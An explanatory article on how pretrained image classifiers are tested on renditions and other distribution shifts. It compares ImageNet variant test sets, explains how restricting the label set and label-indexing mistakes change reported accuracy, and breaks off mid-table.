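# Testing Pretrained Image Classifiers on Renditions and Other Distribution Shifts, and the Effect of Restricting the Label Set

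## Background: image classifiers, ImageNet and distribution shift

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a class, such as "lighthouse" or "goldfish", from a list of possible classes. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and most people who use one run a *pretrained* copy, whose internal numbers (the weights) somebody else has already fitted to a large collection of images. The usual measure of quality is accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier returns the right class.

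Classifiers that do well on photographs often do much worse on *renditions*, which are depictions of an object other than ordinary photographs, such as paintings, sketches, toys, sculptures and tattoos. The size of the drop depends on the classifier and the test setup, above all on the *label set*, the classes allowed as answers. The effect of the label set is easy to overlook, and it follows directly from how a classifier calculates its answer.

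### From an image to an answer

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced ResNet, a family of networks that many robustness studies use as their baseline. In a ResNet the image passes through a long stack of layers (between 18 and 152 in the original paper's ImageNet models), which boil it down to a list of numbers called features. A final layer then computes 1,000 outputs from the features, one for each class. For class $j$ the output is a weighted sum plus a constant:

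$$o_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, and training sets the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b_j$. The result $o_j$ is the *logit* of class $j$, its raw score. A logit can be negative, and the 1,000 logits don't add up to anything in particular, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function makes them so, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

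Take a toy classifier with only five classes and show it a cartoon of a lighthouse. Suppose it produces these (invented) logits:

| Class | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| comic book | 4.0 | 54.60 | 56.2% |
| lighthouse | 3.5 | 33.12 | 34.1% |
| castle | 2.0 | 7.39 | 7.6% |
| goldfish | 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.7% |
| envelope | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.4% |

The highest score belongs to "comic book", so that is the classifier's answer, and it is wrong. (It is an understandable mistake, since pictures of comic books are full of drawings.)

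The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* points out that exponentiation preserves order, so the class with the largest logit is always the most probable, and a tester who only wants the answer can skip the softmax. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all five leaves them unchanged. The gap of 0.5 between the top two makes "comic book" $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as probable as "lighthouse", whatever the other three logits are. The probabilities always sum to 1 *over the classes on the list*. The formula has no option for "none of these", so the toy classifier will still divide 100% among comic books, lighthouses, castles, goldfish and envelopes when it is shown a giraffe.

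*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of images whose highest-scoring class is the correct one. *Softmax Regression Implementation*, a later chapter of the same textbook, writes it for $n$ images as

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left(\arg\max_j o^{(i)}_j = y^{(i)}\right)$$

where $y^{(i)}$ is the correct class of image $i$, and the term in the sum is 1 if the top class matches it and 0 otherwise. The lighthouse cartoon scores a plain 0. Its *margin*, the correct class's logit minus the highest competing logit, is 3.5 − 4.0 = −0.5, and top-1 accuracy treats a margin of −0.5 exactly like a margin of −20. Top-5 accuracy is more lenient and accepts the correct class anywhere among the five highest scores. The difference is large enough to mislead: the 3.57% error rate that won He and colleagues the 2015 ImageNet competition was a top-5 figure for several networks combined,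 while a single 34-layer ResNet of theirs had a top-1 error of 25.03%.

### ImageNet-1K

The 1,000 classes come from ImageNet, an image collection that takes its categories from WordNet (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009, *ImageNet*). WordNet is a database of English that groups synonyms into sets ("synsets") and arranges the sets in a hierarchy of kinds. One branch runs from mammal through placental, carnivore, canine, dog and working dog down to husky. By August 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 synsets.

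Most classifiers are trained on a much smaller part of ImageNet, called ImageNet-1K, which was used in an annual competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain that the organisers picked 1,000 synsets so that none is an ancestor of another. "Dog" is therefore not a class, though 120 breeds of dog are. The dataset has 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class, and 50,000 validation images, with 50 per class. The organisers have not released the labels for a further 100,000 test images, so "accuracy on ImageNet" in a research paper nearly always means accuracy on the validation images. According to the ImageNet website, the dataset has not changed since 2012.

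ImageNet's creators found candidate images for each synset by entering its synonyms, in English and in translation, into several image search engines. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. A worker saw the definition of one class and a set of candidate images, and picked out the images that contained the object. Few labels were wrong by this standard. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the competition's test images by hand, they found five errors.

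But Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues noted in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) that the original workers never chose between classes, or even knew what the other classes were. The team had people re-annotate 10,000 validation images and found objects from two or more classes in over a fifth of them. The two findings are compatible. An ImageNet label nearly always describes something in the picture correctly, but it may not be the best of the 1,000 possible labels. The original workers never had to choose the best one, although whether a classifier's top-1 answer counts as correct depends on that choice.

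For renditions, one line in the workers' instructions matters more than all of this. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) quotes it as "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which repeated the collection process to build a new test set, reproduces the original worker's screen and confirms that it asked workers to leave out drawings and paintings. Some drawings probably got in anyway, such as those in comic books, but a network trained only on ImageNet-1K still has very few paintings of lighthouses to learn from.

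### Distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a systematic difference between the images a model is trained on and the images it is tested on. The name comes from statistics, where each image $x$ and its label $y$ are modeled as a draw from a probability distribution $P(x, y)$. Under distribution shift, the training and test data come from different distributions.

A distribution shift can change the images or the mix of classes. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) gives the standard definitions. In *covariate shift* (a covariate is an input), $P(x)$ changes while the rule that connects images to labels, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. The example in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) is a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and tested on drawings of dogs. In *label shift*, $P(y)$ changes, so some classes become more common and others rarer or absent, while the distribution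 of images within each class, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. Usage varies. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses "semantic shift" for a change in the class distribution, mainly the appearance of unseen classes. It counts ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions from 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, as covariate shift.

Real test sets tend to mix the two, and a line of algebra shows how:

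$$P(x) = \sum_y P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

A test set with only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes has $P(y) = 0$ for the other 800. Even if all its images were ordinary ImageNet photographs, the overall mix of images would differ from ImageNet's, and accuracy probably would too, because some classes are harder than others. Replacing the photographs with renditions also changes $P(x \mid y)$. A drop in accuracy from the whole of ImageNet to a 200-class set of paintings is therefore due partly to the paintings and partly to the choice of classes.

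Calling renditions a "covariate shift" assumes that the right label for a drawing of a dog is still "dog", even though ImageNet's workers were told to reject such drawings. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* uses the term *concept shift* for cases where the definitions of the labels change, and one could argue that renditions are such a case because "lighthouse" in ImageNet always meant "photograph of a lighthouse". People who build rendition tests don't accept this argument. Hendrycks and colleagues cite psychological work in which people recognised scenes from line drawings as quickly and accurately as from photographs, which makes it reasonable to want a classifier to do the same. Whether it should is still a decision about what the classifier is for, and ImageNet data can't settle it.

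Distribution shifts also differ in where the test images come from. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift *natural* if the test set consists of unmodified images, and *synthetic* if somebody altered existing images to test robustness. Synthetic alterations include noise, blur, simulated fog, heavy JPEG compression, and adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to the pixels computed to cause mistakes. A painting of a lighthouse counts as natural because the painter had other reasons for making it and the tester only collected it. If a tester uses a style-transfer program to redo a photograph of a lighthouse in brushstrokes, the result is synthetic, even if it looks much like the painting.

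Synthetic shifts make it easier to tell what caused a loss of accuracy. ImageNet-C, for instance, applies 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to ImageNet's validation photographs, so the scenes and the mix of classes stay the same and any loss comes from the corruption. Natural shifts are closer to what a classifier encounters in practice, but several things usually vary at once. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that it does carry over to renditions, because some ways of distorting the training images helped on both synthetic corruptions and ImageNet-R. Both may well be right, since the seven natural shifts that Taori and colleagues studied included no set of renditions.

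### Three kinds of model

A *supervised classifier*, such as a ResNet, is trained on images with class labels. Its output layer is fixed, and for ImageNet it has 1,000 logits, one for each class. A tester can ignore some of these classes, but adding one requires more training.

A *zero-shot classifier* sorts images into classes named in text, without training on labelled examples of the task. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images and released in 2021. CLIP converts the image into a list of numbers and does the same for each class name, written in a phrase such as "a photo of a lighthouse". The similarity between the image's list and a class's list serves as the logit for that class, so the tester can change the label set by typing different names.

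A *multimodal language model*, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, accepts images and answers in words. It has no separate output for each class, so the tester has to ask a question and match the reply to a class. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, listed all 1,000 ImageNet class names in the prompt and told the model to reply with exactly one of them.

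### One model, several accuracies

With all five classes available, the toy classifier labels the cartoon lighthouse "comic book", which is wrong. If the test set contains no comic books, the tester can remove that class before looking for the highest score, a step known as label masking. The answer then becomes "lighthouse", which is correct, even though the image, the weights and the four remaining logits are unchanged. If the same happens for 100 images in a test of 1,000, accuracy rises by ten percentage points without any improvement in the classifier.

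Part of the effect comes from the number of classes. Random guessing is right 0.1% of the time with 1,000 classes, 0.5% with 200 and 25% with four. Accuracy also depends on which wrong answers are included. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave language models four options per image, one of them correct. Accuracy was 10–15% lower when the wrong options came from classes that a strong supervised classifier tends to confuse with the right one than when they were picked at random.

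With language models, accuracy also depends on when the list of class names is introduced. Kisel and colleagues let the open model LLaVA-OneVision label images in its own words, then used software to match each reply to the closest of the 1,000 class names. It scored 62.0%. On the same images, it scored 43.4% when the prompt included the 1,000 names and any reply that matched none of them counted as an error. GPT-4o instead improved with the list, from 70.9% with free replies to 75.4%. A reported accuracy of 60% on a set of paintings is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which other answers the model could have given and how it chose among them.

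## Choosing a test set: ImageNet-R and the other ImageNet variants

Most people who test a classifier on renditions use an existing test set, so they inherit its maker's decisions about which classes to include, where to search for images and which images to discard. The rule for discarding images can alone change accuracy by more than ten points, even when every label is correct. ImageNet-R, the best-known set of mixed renditions, illustrates most of the decisions involved in making such a set.

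### Collecting renditions

For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues collected the kinds of pictures that ImageNet's workers had to reject. They searched mainly on Flickr, pairing class names with style words, as in "lighthouse cartoon". Other style words included "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "plush object", "sculpture", "tattoo", "toy" and "video game". Mechanical Turk workers then picked out the images that were renditions of the class. Graduate students checked the selection and kept an image only if its label was correct and no second label applied. The set has 30,000 images of 200 classes.

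The students' check removed images with several correct labels, which are common in ImageNet itself, so a wrong answer on ImageNet-R is more likely to be a real mistake. However, some ordinary photographs got past the check.

Some of the images Hendrycks and colleagues used are line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced that set, which was built to match the ImageNet validation set in size and classes. Wang and colleagues searched Google Images for "sketch of" plus the class name, limited the results to black and white, and started with 100 images per class. They then deleted by hand any images that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. They aimed for 50 sketches in each of the 1,000 classes and added flipped and rotated copies where they had fewer.

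The ImageNet-R team cleaned the ImageNet-Sketch images further by removing mirrored duplicates, entirely black images, and the whole "pirate ship" class, which Wang and colleagues had collected incorrectly. All of these remain in ImageNet-Sketch itself. The mirrored duplicates make that test set look larger than it is, because a classifier that fails on a drawing will probably fail on its mirror image too.

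The size of ImageNet-Sketch is slightly uncertain. Wang and colleagues give it as 50,000 images, but the copy in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue has 50,889. The results Wang and colleagues report fit the larger number better. AlexNet classified 6,123 sketches correctly, an accuracy of 12.04%, which implies about 50,860 images.

Good scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are not two independent pieces of evidence, because ImageNet-R contains drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 drawings per class, so its drawings could make up as much as a third of ImageNet-R. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) treats ImageNet-Sketch as semantically a subset of ImageNet-R. That is a fair description of the style, but ImageNet-Sketch also covers 800 classes that ImageNet-R lacks.

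A single accuracy figure on ImageNet-R also averages over very different problems. A photograph of a bronze lion has the shading, depth and background of an ordinary photograph. A line drawing of a lion has none of these, and a tattoo of a lion is surrounded by skin. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can fail on different styles, so it helps to look at the errors as well as the score.

### Two hundred classes or a thousand

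Hendrycks and colleagues restricted ImageNet-R to 200 classes partly because people don't make renditions of everything; pictures of strawberries were easier to find than pictures of radiators. They also wanted fewer labeling errors. With all 1,000 classes, their workers would have had to tell a Norwich terrier from a Norfolk terrier in a cartoon, which is hard even in a photograph. Finally, they wanted the classifier's mistakes to be egregious, rather than confusions between similar classes such as two breeds of terrier.

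These are good reasons, but the resulting classes are far from a random sample of ImageNet because they lean towards things that people like to draw, sew and sculpt. A classifier's accuracy on them is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle drawings of less popular subjects, such as radiators. Published renditions of popular subjects may also be more standardised than those of unpopular ones. For example, most cartoon lighthouses have stripes.

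ImageNet-Sketch avoids this selection by covering every class, but some of its images are ambiguous as a result. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy is 12.04% on ImageNet-Sketch and 56.5% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Some of that drop is a failure to recognise shapes, but some must come from black-and-white sketches that don't contain enough detail to identify a breed or species. Among the errors that Wang and colleagues list, AlexNet classified a sketch of an Afghan hound as a mop, with 74% confidence, apparently because of the fur. It also classified a sketch of red wine as a goblet, which top-1 accuracy counts as equally wrong even though part of the picture was a goblet.

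### Selecting images by a classifier's mistakes

Researchers can also make a test set hard by *adversarial filtering*, which means collecting a large pool of images, running a classifier on it, and keeping only the images the classifier gets wrong. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used this method to build ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. They did so because classifiers often get ordinary test images right by using shortcuts, such as recognising a cow by the green pasture behind it, and filtering removes images that such shortcuts solve.

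The filter consisted of two ResNet-50s. The team had fine-tuned one of them on the 200 classes. The other was an ordinary 1,000-class network, of which they used only the 200 relevant logits. For dragonflies, the selection went as follows:

1. The team downloaded 81,413 dragonfly images from iNaturalist, a website where people upload and label photographs of wildlife.
2. They ran both networks on ten different crops of each image. They removed the image if any crop produced the right answer, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925 images.
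3. They cut this to a shortlist of 1,452 in which no single confusion, such as dragonfly with one particular other class, appeared more than 15 times.
4. They picked 80 clear images by hand, each showing only one class.

About one image in a thousand was kept. The number kept in the last step depended on the team's time as well as image quality, since they could have picked hundreds more. A new ResNet-50 that they trained from scratch scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A, while ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

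It would be a mistake to conclude that ResNet-50 recognises 2% of the dragonflies it meets. The score is low because the team removed the images that a ResNet-50 could recognise. If $f$ is the model used as the filter and $g$ is any other model, then $g$'s accuracy on the filtered set is

$$P(g \text{ is right} \mid f \text{ is wrong})$$

This depends on how accurate $g$ is and how much its mistakes resemble those of $f$. Suppose models A and B each classify 800 of 1,000 images correctly. Both are right on 700, only A is right on 100, only B is right on another 100, and both are wrong on the last 100. If the tester keeps only the images that A misclassifies, 200 remain. A scores 0% on them and B scores 50%, although the two were equally accurate on the full pool. Filtering with B instead would reverse the result.

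This matters less for ImageNet-A if other models share ResNet-50's weaknesses, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that many do. DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, which were not used in the filtering, scored 2.16% and 2.11%. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A gave no clear improvement on the remaining 20%. So the images expose a real problem that is hard to fix, which is what the team wanted to show.

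Comparisons between models are less reliable. *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, lists results for 27 models. AlexNet scores 1.77% and ResNet-18 scores 1.15%, although ResNet-18 is about 13 points better on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The reversal is only 0.62 points, but it is what we would expect if the filter penalises networks for resembling ResNet-50. DeiT-small, a vision transformer (a network built without the convolutions that ResNets use), scores 19.1%. Some of its lead may be real robustness, and some may come from failing on different images than ResNet-50 does. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest another cause, a training technique that also raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about four points.

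ImageNet-A has 200 classes, like ImageNet-R, but a different 200. Its classes were chosen partly so that errors would be plainly wrong, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. It leaves out rare classes such as "snow leopard", classes whose appearance had changed since 2012, such as "iPod", and classes that often serve as a backdrop, such as "valley". The supplementary materials print two different class lists under the heading for ImageNet-A. The first includes "snow leopard", "strawberry" and "pirate ship", so it is probably the list for ImageNet-R. The second fits the paper's description of ImageNet-A. A tester who used the first list to restrict the answers on ImageNet-A would remove classes such as "envelope", and no classifier could then label a picture of an envelope correctly.

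ImageNet-R was almost certainly not limited to images that ResNet-50 models misclassify, although TensorFlow's catalogue describes it that way. If it had been, its scores would exaggerate how badly ResNets handle renditions, for the same reason as with ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues describe filtering by crowd workers and graduate students, with no such step, and report that a ResNet-50 classifies 36.1% of the finished set correctly. A ResNet-50 would be unlikely to score that high on a set filtered like ImageNet-A. The catalogue's description probably belongs to ImageNet-A.

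### Selection by people

Human checkers can also unintentionally change the difficulty of a test set. The clearest evidence comes from ImageNetV2, the set of new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating ImageNet's procedure. They took candidate images from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as ImageNet's, and showed them to workers in grids of 48. At least ten workers saw each image. An image's *selection frequency* is the share of those workers who selected it as an example of the class.

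From the same pool the team then drew three test sets of 10,000 images, with ten images for each of the 1,000 classes, and removed incorrect labels by hand. The sets differ only in the rule for choosing among the candidates:

| Rule | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy from the original ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Match the selection frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
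| Take images that at least 70% of workers selected | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most-selected images of each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The rule alone changes average accuracy by about 14 points, which is as large as the whole range among the convolutional networks the team tested, excluding AlexNet and networks of similar accuracy. Studies that report "ImageNetV2" without further detail usually mean the version that matches the original frequencies. Researchers dispute whether the accuracy drop of nearly 12 points on that version is real or partly a product of how the team estimated those frequencies.

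If checkers drop every cartoon they hesitate over, the labels in a rendition set become more reliable, but the remaining cartoons become easier to classify. A classifier's accuracy on two rendition sets with the same classes and styles could differ by many points for this reason. ImageNetV2 can't measure performance on renditions, since its workers were told to avoid them, but it is useful for checking whether a classifier copes with new photographs.

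### Finding out what caused the errors

When a classifier fails on a painting in ImageNet-R, the cause could be the brushstrokes, the colors, the distorted proportions, the background or all of these. Other test sets change fewer things at a time.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made Stylized-ImageNet to isolate texture. They used AdaIN, a fast style-transfer program that mostly preserves outlines, to replace the texture of every ImageNet image with that of a randomly chosen painting from a collection of 79,434. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 92.9% on ordinary validation images and 16.4% on the restyled ones. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled images reached 79.0% on restyled validation images, so most of them still contain enough information to identify the object, but the ordinary network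 had not learned to use it.

The team also tested BagNets, networks that treat an image only as a collection of small patches. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet but only 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet, even after training on restyled images. Local texture is thus enough to classify much of ImageNet but little of Stylized-ImageNet. Renditions can also lack the original texture. A plush elephant, for example, has an elephant's shape but not its skin, which helps explain why renditions are hard for classifiers trained on photographs.

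A restyled photograph keeps the pose, proportions and composition that the camera recorded, while a painter or cartoonist can change them. A cartoonist might, for example, give a lighthouse a face and leave out the sea. A classifier could therefore do well on Stylized-ImageNet and badly on cartoons. The label set also varies between studies. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* uses a 16-class version, on which random guessing is right 6.25% of the time.

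ImageNet-C isolates poor image quality. Its corruptions make 75 versions of every validation photograph, or 3.75 million images in all. The set's makers, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, didn't simply average the error rates, because some corruptions are much harder than others. For corruption $c$ at severity $s$, let $E_{s,c}$ be the model's top-1 error. The *corruption error* compares it with the error of AlexNet:

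$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The *mCE* is the mean over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7. This means that ResNet-50 makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it gets 76.7% of the images wrong. Some studies use only part of the set. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), for instance, tests only at the highest severity, which reduces the set to 750,000 images, so its results can't be compared with averages over all five levels.

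ImageNet-C is a good test for a classifier that will run on blurry or noisy photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues checked this with 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the Flickr photographs. But ImageNet-C contains no renditions, and an object under simulated fog still has its photographic shape and much of its texture. LAION-C, a later set of distortions, addresses the different problem of finding images unlike anything in a web-trained model's training data.

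ObjectNet varies how people photograph an object. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked 5,982 workers to photograph things in their own homes. An app told each worker which of four rooms to use, which of 50 ways to turn the object and which of three viewpoints to photograph it from, all chosen at random. The team started with a list of 420 household objects and dropped those that were hard to move, dangerous, private, confusing or too rare, which left 313 classes. They received 95,824 photographs and kept 50,000. They removed some because workers without the right object had photographed a picture of it on a screen.

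Only 113 of ObjectNet's classes overlap with ImageNet's, and the overlap need not be one-to-one. A copy of the dataset on Hugging Face lists the matching ImageNet classes for each ObjectNet class. Six networks trained on ImageNet were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet's images of the shared classes than on ImageNet's. Seven human annotators were correct about 95% of the time.

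Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the loss to their controls. For a ResNet-152, accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst backgrounds, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because the team sorted the conditions from best to worst within each class before averaging over classes, which would produce a gap even if background made no difference. With roughly 40 photographs per class in each room, chance could produce a gap of ten points or more. The overall drop doesn't depend on this analysis and is far too large to be due to chance.

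### Photographs and drawings of the same classes

Measuring how much a change in style lowers a classifier's accuracy requires photographs and renditions of the same classes. DomainNet, introduced in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018), contains both. It has 345 classes in six domains: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick drawings. Its creators searched the web for each class name together with the name of a domain, and kept 423,500 of the 1.2 million images they found. They added 500 drawings per class by players of the online game *Quick, Draw!*, for a total of about 596,000 images.

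DomainNet's advantage over ImageNet-R is that a tester can compare domains, such as clip art and paintings, over the same list of classes. However, its classes differ from ImageNet's, so an ImageNet classifier can be tested only on classes that someone has matched between the two lists. Researchers also tend to use DomainNet to study how well a model trained in some domains transfers to others. *Mutual Learning Network for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020), for example, sets aside 70% of each domain for training. Accuracies from such studies are weak evidence of how well a pretrained classifier that has never seen DomainNet would do on it.

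The eight sets compare as follows:

| Test set | Kind of shift | Images | Classes | Overlap with ImageNet's 1,000 | How the makers selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | Renditions in many styles | 30,000 | 200 | All 200 | Style searches, crowd workers, then graduate students |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 50,000 (50,889 in TensorFlow's copy) | 1,000 | All | Google searches, manual cleaning, flipped and rotated copies |
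| ImageNet-A | Photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong | 7,500 | 200 | All 200 | Filtering by two ResNet-50s, then by hand |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, same procedure | 10,000 per version | 1,000 | All | Share of crowd workers who selected the image |
| ObjectNet | Unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 50,000 | 313 | 113 | New photographs to order, manual check |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Textures of paintings | 50,000 for validation | 1,000 | All | None: every ImageNet image, restyled |
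| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather, digital damage | 3.75 million | 1,000 | All | None: every validation image, 75 times |
| DomainNet | Photographs and five other styles | About 596,000 | 345 | Partial, needs matching | Web searches with filtering, plus game drawings |

All of these are large enough for a reliable overall score. For an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ independent images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

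$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At an accuracy of 50%, this gives a margin of about 1 point for ImageNetV2's 10,000 images and 0.6 points for ImageNet-R's 30,000. Results for single classes are much less certain. The margin is 8 points for ImageNet-R, which averages 150 images per class, and 14 points for ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50, and allowing for ImageNet-Sketch's flipped copies would widen it further. ImageNetV2 has ten images per class, which is too few to conclude anything about a single class such as lighthouses.

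### Newer sets

*CNS-Bench* (2025) is one of two sets from that year that generate their images instead of collecting them. It contains pictures of ImageNet classes with 14 shifts that a tester can make stronger or weaker. Eight are rendition styles that closely follow ImageNet-R's: cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo. The other six are weather conditions such as heavy snow and sandstorms. Unlike with ImageNet-R, a tester can find out how cartoonish a picture has to become before the classifier fails. The drawback is that the test depends on the image generator. If the generator draws the wrong object, the label is wrong, and its tattoo images may cover a narrower range than real tattoos.

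*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) also uses style transfer, with 800 style images in 20 categories. Some categories are kinds of art, such as fauvism and rayonism, and others are natural scenes, such as swamps, clouds and hurricanes. The dataset is meant for studying how models respond to known biases deliberately added to data. Photographs restyled after natural scenes are irrelevant to testing whether a classifier recognises paintings.

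The older sets are still in use. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R to evaluate methods that adjust a model while it processes test images. So a tester who wants to compare a classifier with published results has a practical reason to start with ImageNet-R, despite the classes it leaves out.

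## Matching the test set's labels to the classifier's outputs

An ImageNet classifier's prediction is the position of its highest logit. Position 437, for example, is "lighthouse". The test images have numbered labels too, so a painted lighthouse must also be labeled 437 before the tester computes any score. Otherwise, the code marks correct predictions as wrong without raising an error, and the tester sees only a low accuracy, which is easy to believe for a set of paintings.

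### How the numbers go wrong

ImageNet's numbering comes from WordNet, where every synset has an identifier such as n02814860. According to Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k*, ImageNet's labels follow the sorted list of these identifiers, starting with tench (0), goldfish (1) and great white shark (2). Pretrained classifiers normally have their outputs in the same order.

Many testers load images with ImageFolder, a tool in the PyTorch software library that expects one folder per class. As PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.datasets.folder* shows, the tool sorts the folder names and numbers them from 0. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 folders named by identifier, this reproduces the official numbering exactly. On a test set with 200 folders it produces the labels 0 to 199, whatever the classes are. Here is the result for an invented test set with five folders:

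| Folder name | Class | Label from the loader | True ImageNet index | Class the model has at the loader's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n01443537 | goldfish | 0 | 1 | tench |
| n02346627 | porcupine | 1 | 334 | goldfish |
| n02814860 | lighthouse | 2 | 437 | great white shark |
| n02980441 | castle | 3 | 483 | tiger shark |
| n03291819 | envelope | 4 | 549 | hammerhead |

A classifier that recognises every lighthouse in this set outputs 437 each time. The code compares 437 with the label 2, so accuracy on lighthouses is 0%. Output 2 means great white shark, so the code counts a lighthouse image as correct only if the classifier mistakes it for a great white shark.

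Because both numberings follow the same sorted order, the gap between them can grow but never shrink. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A both leave out the tench, so the gap is at least 1 from the first folder on, and all 200 labels are wrong.

The error is harder to notice when the missing class is in the middle of the list. Suppose a tester deletes the faulty "pirate ship" folder (index 724) from ImageNet-Sketch. The 724 classes before it keep the right labels, but the labels of the 275 classes after it are off by one. If the classifier's true accuracy is 30% on both groups, it will score about 22%, which looks like an ordinary result.

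Extra folders cause the same problem in reverse. PyTorch's tool treats a stray folder with even one image as a class, which shifts every label after it. By default, the tool stops with an error if a folder contains no images.

Some copies of a dataset may also have folders named 1, 2, 3 and so on. The tool sorts names as text, which puts 10 and 100 before 2. *How and where can i set index for class?*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, recommends adding leading zeros to such names, because one participant remembered Windows and Linux sorting them differently. The current code uses Python's text sorting, which doesn't depend on the operating system, but the zeros are still needed to keep 10 after 2.

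### The 0.08% result

A user of timm, a library of pretrained image models, ran into this problem with ImageNet-A. The user ran timm's validation script on the dataset's 200 folders, and resnet50d, a variant of ResNet-50, scored 0.08% top-1 and 0.49% top-5 accuracy. The same script and model had given normal results on ImageNet's own validation images. DeiT-tiny, a small vision transformer, scored 0.16% on ImageNet-A, although timm's published figure for it was 7.21%.

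The maintainer replied that ImageNet-A contains only some of ImageNet's classes, so the user needed to remap the labels. The maintainer also advised checking that the folders still had their original WordNet names.

The scores are almost exactly what random labels would produce. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images, so a top-1 score of 0.08% is six correct answers, and guessing among 1,000 classes would give 7.5 on average. The top-5 score is 37 correct answers, and guessing would give 37.5 on average.

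The 0.08% score alone would not have proved there was an indexing error. Such errors are especially hard to notice on ImageNet-A because it consists of photographs that ResNet-50s get wrong, so a near-zero score is plausible. timm's notes on its results, in a copy on the code-hosting platform OpenI, give 0% as the typical score of a ResNet-50 on this set. The stronger evidence is DeiT-tiny, whose score fell from 7.21% to 0.16% with the same weights and nominally the same images.

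### Telling an indexing error from a weak classifier

On ImageNet-R the distinction is easier. A ResNet-50 gets 36.1% of those images right, so a score of 0.1% almost certainly comes from the labels. A third possible cause of a low score is an unrestricted label set, where the classifier loses points by naming classes that the test doesn't contain. The three causes leave different traces:

| Cause | Score on the test set | Score on ordinary photographs of the same classes, with the same code | What the "wrong" answers look like |
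|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong indices throughout | Near chance for strong and weak models alike | Also near chance | Many are correct when read as names |
| Real weakness | Usually well above chance, and higher for better models | High | Really wrong, such as "mop" for a sketched dog |
| Unrestricted label set | Lower than with a restricted set, but usually far above chance | Somewhat lower | Many name classes outside the test set |

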